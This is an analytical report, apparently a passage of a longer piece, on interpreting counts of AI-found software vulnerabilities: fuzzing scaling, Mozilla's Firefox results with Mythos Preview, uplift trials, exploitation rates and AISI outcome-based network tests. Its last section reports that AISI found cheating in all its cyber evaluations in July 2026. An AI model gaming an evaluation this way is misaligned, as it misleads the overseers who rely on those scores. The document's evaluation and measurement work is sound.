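|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – |
| 2 | 45 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 55 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 70 | 6.4 |
| 256 | 80 | 25.6 |

Suppose a tool finds 40 vulnerabilities on one machine and five more each time the number of machines doubles. It would need 256 machines to find 80. A rival that finds 50 on eight machines would look better than the first tool did on one, but the first tool would have found 55 on eight.

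Dividing each count by its budget does not correct for unequal budgets, because it favours the smaller one. The tool in the table finds 40 vulnerabilities per machine with one machine and about seven per machine with eight. The average number of machines per vulnerability also understates how many more machines it will take to find the next one. With 256 machines the average is about three per vulnerability, but the last five vulnerabilities took nearly 26 extra machines each.

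Böhme and Falk estimated, rather than measured, how their fuzzers would perform on hundreds of machines. They divided the times from long runs, assuming that twice as many machines would do the same work in half the time. Real machines lose some time coordinating with one another, so the work would take more machine time than they estimated.

The law applies only to one unchanged fuzzer on a fixed set of programs, and it fails if all the bugs are equally easy to find or if only one remains. On the library libxml2, progress suddenly sped up partway through a long run. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner who responded to the result, pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed and that a better fuzzer can reduce the search effort by orders of magnitude.

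A new AI model could do the same, so the law doesn't predict how many more vulnerabilities a better model will find. It is more relevant to running the same model for longer. Ten scans of Pillow produced less than twice as many findings as one. This fits a pattern of diminishing returns, but one program isn't enough to establish the exact curve.

The law also doesn't limit a search that moves on to new software. An agent that searches ten times as many programs may well find ten times as many vulnerabilities, since each new program has easy ones that nobody has found. A large total across thousands of projects may therefore reflect a wide search more than a deep one, and doesn't by itself show whether the agent finds rare flaws.

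Comparisons that seem to use equal budgets can still give one fuzzer an advantage. In eight of the 150 fuzzing papers, computing resources were divided unequally. In four of those, the new fuzzer had time to prepare before the timed run began, and in another it had twice as many processor cores as the fuzzers it was compared with.

Badly chosen settings can make a comparison just as unfair. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) retested fuzzers that use a neural network to decide which parts of an input to change. Their developers had reported large gains over ordinary fuzzers, but in tests that took more than 11 years of processor time, ordinary fuzzers almost always did better. One reason for the difference was that the earlier studies had apparently fed inputs to the programs through files, which is slow. This held back ordinary fuzzers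 most, because they depend on trying inputs quickly. Comparing an AI agent with a badly configured fuzzer would be unfair in the same way.

### What to report alongside a count

A reader needs the following information to interpret a count of vulnerabilities from an AI agent:

- **Runs.** The number of runs on each program, including any that failed or found nothing, with the model, prompt and harness for each.
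- **Spread.** The lowest, median and highest number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run, and how many vulnerabilities appeared in one run, in two runs and so on. The Pillow scans show why the counts alone are not enough.
- **Cost.** Computing time or money for the whole search, including filtering and failed attempts, plus the hours people spent preparing the harness and checking findings.
- **Findings against effort.** A graph of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities as the search went on, separately for each program or group of programs. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, the search stopped early.

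Outsiders could use the figures on spread to calculate the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates. They could use the graph to compare two tools at any budget both had reached, without assuming that Böhme and Falk's law holds for agents.

Anthropic reached its total of ten thousand after a month of searching, which could have meant scanning each program once or hundreds of times. These two possibilities would support very different conclusions about how many vulnerabilities are left.

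## From a count of vulnerabilities to a claim of uplift

In its May 2026 update, Anthropic cited Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser as evidence of what Mythos Preview can do. Mozilla had used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in version 150, more than ten times the count of 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 in version 148.

A claim that the model makes attackers or defenders more capable needs more than these two counts. It depends on four premises:

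1. The findings are real, distinct and relevant to security.
2. Existing tools or people would not have found them at a similar cost.
3. The gain comes from the model, and not from a better harness or more effort.
4. Finding them changes what attackers or defenders can achieve.

If all four premises are true, the model gives its users uplift. Mozilla's engineers fixed the bugs in their own code, so there is little reason to doubt that the Firefox findings are real. But a reader can accept all 271 findings and still reject any of the other three premises.

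### Would fuzzers have found the same flaws?

Firefox was a hard target. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes decades of fuzzing, static analysis and security review, yet Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown bugs. The twelve sample reports in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* include a 20-year-old bug and a 15-year-old one. A third could be triggered by just a tiny web page with an oddly specified table, but fuzzers had missed it for years.

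Mozilla's fuzzing had missed these bugs, but that doesn't show that agents are better than fuzzers, because a new method always has an advantage on code that an older one has already searched. If agents had come first, the bugs left in Firefox would be the ones agents miss, and the first fuzzer would look just as impressive. Mozilla itself compares the present with the early days of fuzzing. A claim of uplift, though, depends much less on this history than on how much the model adds to the tools people already have, on the code as it is now.

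The older tools could have found some of the bugs that the model found. Of the 112 reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla in February, 90 concerned bugs that Mozilla did not class as security problems. Some of these minor bugs were assertion failures, in which a program stops because a check written by its programmers has failed, and fuzzers often find those. Others were logic errors of kinds that fuzzers had not uncovered.

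A larger fuzzing budget doesn't help with many logic errors, because a fuzzer won't report a broken password check, for example, if its oracle can't recognise one. For memory errors, more fuzzing is a viable alternative to using an agent, although each additional bug takes more machine time than the last. A fair test would give an agent and a fuzzer the same code and the same budget, and compare the confirmed vulnerabilities each finds.

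*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes continuously. Maintainers confirmed 26 of them. The agents evidently added something to the existing fuzzing, but the system includes its own fuzzer, so the count can't show how much extra fuzzing alone would have achieved. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes agents that start from a known bug and look for similar ones. They found new bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, where another AI agent had already found vulnerabilities. That comparison is between two agents, so it doesn't show how much it would cost to find the same bugs by fuzzing.

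Mozilla says it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Outsiders had reported 41 of them. Mozilla's staff had found a little over 300 with Mythos Preview and about 37 with fuzzing and other older techniques, but the effort behind each method was not equal.

### Trials of people with and without AI

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. That doesn't rule out uplift, because it leaves out how long the researcher would have needed. In 2025 Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources. At that rate, 271 bugs would have taken nine to fourteen months. The comparison shows that the model was faster than Mozilla's existing effort, but not that it was cheaper than a larger effort would have been, since Mozilla could have hired more researchers.

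The direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges that included three complete attacks, each a chain of steps. Half could use AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

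Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, the share of participants who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among the technically skilled. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, but the trial divided 157 people by both skill and access to AI, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. The models also refused some requests from half of the people with access, so the result partly reflects the models' safeguards.

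The original trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus models of early 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers' instructions were simple and required no real knowledge of security, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

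The follow-up had no new control group. One model also saved time by building on what another model had left in the target system, so some of the times may be too short. But the agent solved all the harder challenges, which almost nobody in the trial had solved. A gap that wide is good evidence of uplift even without random assignment, though the evidence is about attacking practice systems and applies only indirectly to finding unknown flaws in a browser.

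IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain most. The competition teams probably chose whether to use AI, so differences in preparation could explain some of their results. RAND's participants did not have that choice, which makes its trial the better evidence, at least for the chatbots of 2025.

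### The cost of each real vulnerability

Comparing an agent with the alternatives requires a full price that includes the work of checking its findings:

cost per real vulnerability = (search cost + checking cost) / number of real vulnerabilities

If checking each finding takes c hours and a share p of the findings are real (the precision), reviewers spend c/p hours for every real vulnerability. When each check takes four hours, that is 4.3 hours at 94% precision and 40 hours at 10%.

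Suppose two agents each use $500 of computing for every real vulnerability they find, but one has a precision of 94% and the other 10%. A reviewer costs $100 an hour, while an automatic check costs $1 per finding.

| Cost per real vulnerability | 94% precision | 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $500 | $500 |
| Checking by a person | $426 | $4,000 |
| Total with a person | $926 | $4,500 |
| Checking automatically | $1 | $10 |
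| Total with an automatic check | $501 | $510 |

The less precise agent makes nine false reports for every real one. It costs nearly five times as much as the other agent when people check the reports, but almost the same when the check is automatic.

The $500 search cost is probably too low for heavily audited software. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be serious. If the search cost were $3,000, the totals with human checking would be $3,426 and $7,000. Precision would matter less, but the lower precision would still roughly double the total.

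Mozilla's experience shows how much the method of checking matters. In its early trials, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read code without running it and produced too many false positives to be practical at scale. Mozilla's later harness has the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug, which removes claims the model can't reproduce.

Attackers can also try every finding on their own copy of the software and discard the failures, and it doesn't matter to them whether the maintainers would call the flaw a vulnerability. Low precision therefore burdens maintainers who receive unchecked reports much more than it limits attackers. The curl maintainers rejected most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported. This is a fair criticism of the scanner, but it doesn't show that curl is safe from an attacker who runs a similar one.

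Attackers do have an extra cost, because a test case that crashes a program proves there is a bug but is rarely enough for an attack. They also need an exploit, which uses the bug to do something harmful. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to get Opus 4.6 to exploit the bugs it had found in Firefox. Two attempts succeeded, but the exploits worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox and some other protections. Anthropic estimated that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

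An attacker using Opus 4.6 would therefore have gained much less than the count of 22 suggests. This changed with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used to turn a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine in under a day and for less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security.

### Model, harness or effort?

Between the two Firefox counts, Mozilla and Anthropic changed almost everything about the search.

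| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla |
| Time | Two weeks | Not published |
| Scope | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, starting with the JavaScript engine | Files and functions chosen by people and automatic signals |
| High severity | 14 | 180 |
| Lower severity | 8 | 91 |
| Total | 22 | 271 |

Differences in severity don't explain the increase, since Mozilla rated 64% of the first group and 66% of the second as high severity. Mozilla assigns these ratings from symptoms, such as an AddressSanitizer report that the program used memory it had already released, and generally doesn't try to build an exploit, so the ratings don't prove that an attacker could use the bugs. In most cases an attacker would need to combine several bugs to take over Firefox.

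If the count were of CVEs rather than bugs, Mythos Preview would appear to have done worse than Opus 4.6. Each of the 22 got its own CVE, but Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, so three CVEs cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor because the official advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude. Mozilla later published severity ratings that contradict this inference, and explained that the three credited CVEs were for bugs Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months before.

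The harness is the main rival explanation. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic reported in February, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing systems. It tuned the instructions while watching Opus 4.6 work, then ran many searches in parallel, each on a separate temporary machine and aimed at a particular file. It also connected the harness to its usual process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes. This system was already finding serious bugs with publicly available models when Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better techniques, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

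Mozilla's April figures allow a rough estimate of uplift. Of the bugs fixed that month, a little over 300 came from Mythos Preview and roughly 37 came from other models running in the same system, a ratio of about eight to one. That ratio may overstate the uplift. The harness was similar, but Mozilla may have put less effort into running older models once it had a better one. The ratio may also understate the uplift, because older models had already found some of the easier bugs, which left fewer for Mythos Preview.

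Anthropic's exploit tests provide much better evidence that the model matters, because both models had the same task. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and Opus 4.6 did so twice. Help Net Security points out that every attempt began with a known crash, that the test left out Firefox's sandbox, and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. Those conditions limit what the result implies for real attacks, but they applied equally to both models.

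Anthropic makes a similar comparison for finding flaws. It has its models search open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a scale from one to five. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports the results for about 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in data. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, in ten fully patched targets.

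A larger budget might have narrowed these gaps. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. But in the exploit test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in 250 attempts. At that rate, it would need about 90 times as many attempts to match 181 exploits, and there may be vulnerabilities it could never exploit.

Anyone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether the model or the harness was mainly responsible for the 271 Firefox repairs. If it was the harness, attackers could build one around a public model, and withholding Mythos Preview would achieve little. The exploit results suggest that withholding it did deny attackers some capability in the spring of 2026. The case is weaker for discovery alone, because Mozilla found many vulnerabilities with publicly available models.

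### How often attackers exploit what AI finds

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) checked 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI against VulnCheck's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, for the first half of 2026. Garrity drew the 1,061 from public credits to Anthropic and from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Fourteen of them, or 1.3%, were on the list. He puts the rate for all vulnerabilities at 1.4%, and concludes that flaws found with AI are not inherently more likely to be exploited than others.

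The two rates match less closely than they seem to. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found vulnerabilities could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1.4% is also a different kind of figure, because its numerator, the 495 vulnerabilities added to the list in those six months, includes many published earlier, while its denominator counts only new CVEs.

The age of the vulnerabilities matters, because attackers often take months to exploit a published flaw. The median delay between a CVE's publication and its addition to the list was 80 days. Garrity's numbers imply that about 35,000 CVEs were published in the half-year and that about 200, or 0.6%, reached the list within 31 days of publication. The 1.3% could be higher or lower than normal, depending on how old the 1,061 vulnerabilities were. Anthropic began its programme with partners only in April, so most of the resulting CVEs were too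 new for their exploitation rate to mean much. By the end of the period, attackers had exploited one of the 126 CVEs that Garrity traced to the programme. In November VulnCheck counted two exploited CVEs among the 442 it credits to Anthropic. A rate of 1.4% would give about six, but many of the 442 were still recent.

Patching makes a low exploitation rate hard to interpret. If maintainers repair a flaw before its details become public and users update quickly, attackers have little to gain from it. A low rate could mean that the flaws were useless to attackers or that they were patched in time. The kind of software also matters. Plug-ins and other software for managing websites made up a third of the exploited vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's searches have concentrated on widely used open-source code.

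The figures also leave out most of what people have found with AI, because nearly all of Anthropic's candidates still had no CVE. More importantly, the 1,061 came from people who report vulnerabilities. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the 1.3% is almost no evidence about how much attackers gain from searching for flaws themselves.

Two other figures in Garrity's report are more relevant to attackers. The share of exploited vulnerabilities that showed signs of attack on or before the day their CVE was published fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. If AI had given attackers many unknown flaws, one would expect that share to rise, although defenders often discover such attacks late. Over the same period, the median delay before exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. This could mean that AI is helping attackers exploit flaws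 that are already public, but Garrity doesn't establish a cause.

Garrity thinks access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders than attackers. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. It predicts that AI will speed up important stages of an attack and make sophisticated exploitation easier. These views are compatible if AI gives defenders more flaws to fix but also gives attackers more time to exploit them before they are fixed.

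How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they can fix vulnerabilities. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and companies working on their own software can also move fast. Anthropic reports that its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while volunteer maintainers had fixed only a small share of the serious bugs reported to them. AI might also make repairs faster but less secure. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes to test this hypothesis in a controlled trial of people fixing vulnerabilities with and without a language model.

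A repair protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. Runs of the same model tend to find the same vulnerabilities, which in this case helps defenders. If attackers search with similar models, the flaws Mozilla has already fixed are the ones they would have been most likely to find.

A count of vulnerabilities doesn't show some of the protection that software already has. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a class of sandbox escapes. When its engineers read the harness's logs, they saw that the model had tried such escapes many times and failed.

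### Tests scored by outcome

Evaluators can avoid many of the problems with counts by giving a model a goal and recording whether the model reaches it. False alarms and duplicates then don't affect the score, except by using up time and money.

AISI builds simulated company networks for this purpose. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

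The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence of a more capable model. It also measures something closer to what an attacker wants than any count of bugs does, because the models had to exploit weaknesses as well as find them. But AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public would not get the same help. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

Exploit benchmarks work similarly, but score how far a model gets. In 41 test environments that Anthropic describes, every model tested could trigger the vulnerability it was given. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the sandbox around the JavaScript engine, which it did in more than half of the environments. A test that counted only triggered vulnerabilities would have given all the models about the same score.

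Other outcome tests find a smaller advantage for the newer model. The security company Irregular sets models concrete goals on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra clearly did better, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges. It also succeeded more often on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Judging the model by a single solved network, however hard, would oversimplify what it can do.

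AISI already uses an outcome to judge a developer's risk rating. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considers its network result to support that rating. A threshold based on the number of vulnerabilities found would be easy to cross by searching more programs, and crossing it would be hard to interpret. Such a threshold could also miss a change like the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose Firefox counts differed by a factor of 12 and exploit results by a factor of 90.

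Outcome tests have their own weaknesses. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so an evaluator has to check how a model reached the goal as well as whether it did. The tests also rarely include active defenders. AISI's network had none, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need them because models can already beat systems that no one is actively defending. Adding defenders makes a test much more expensive, and the result depends on how good they are and whether they have AI too.
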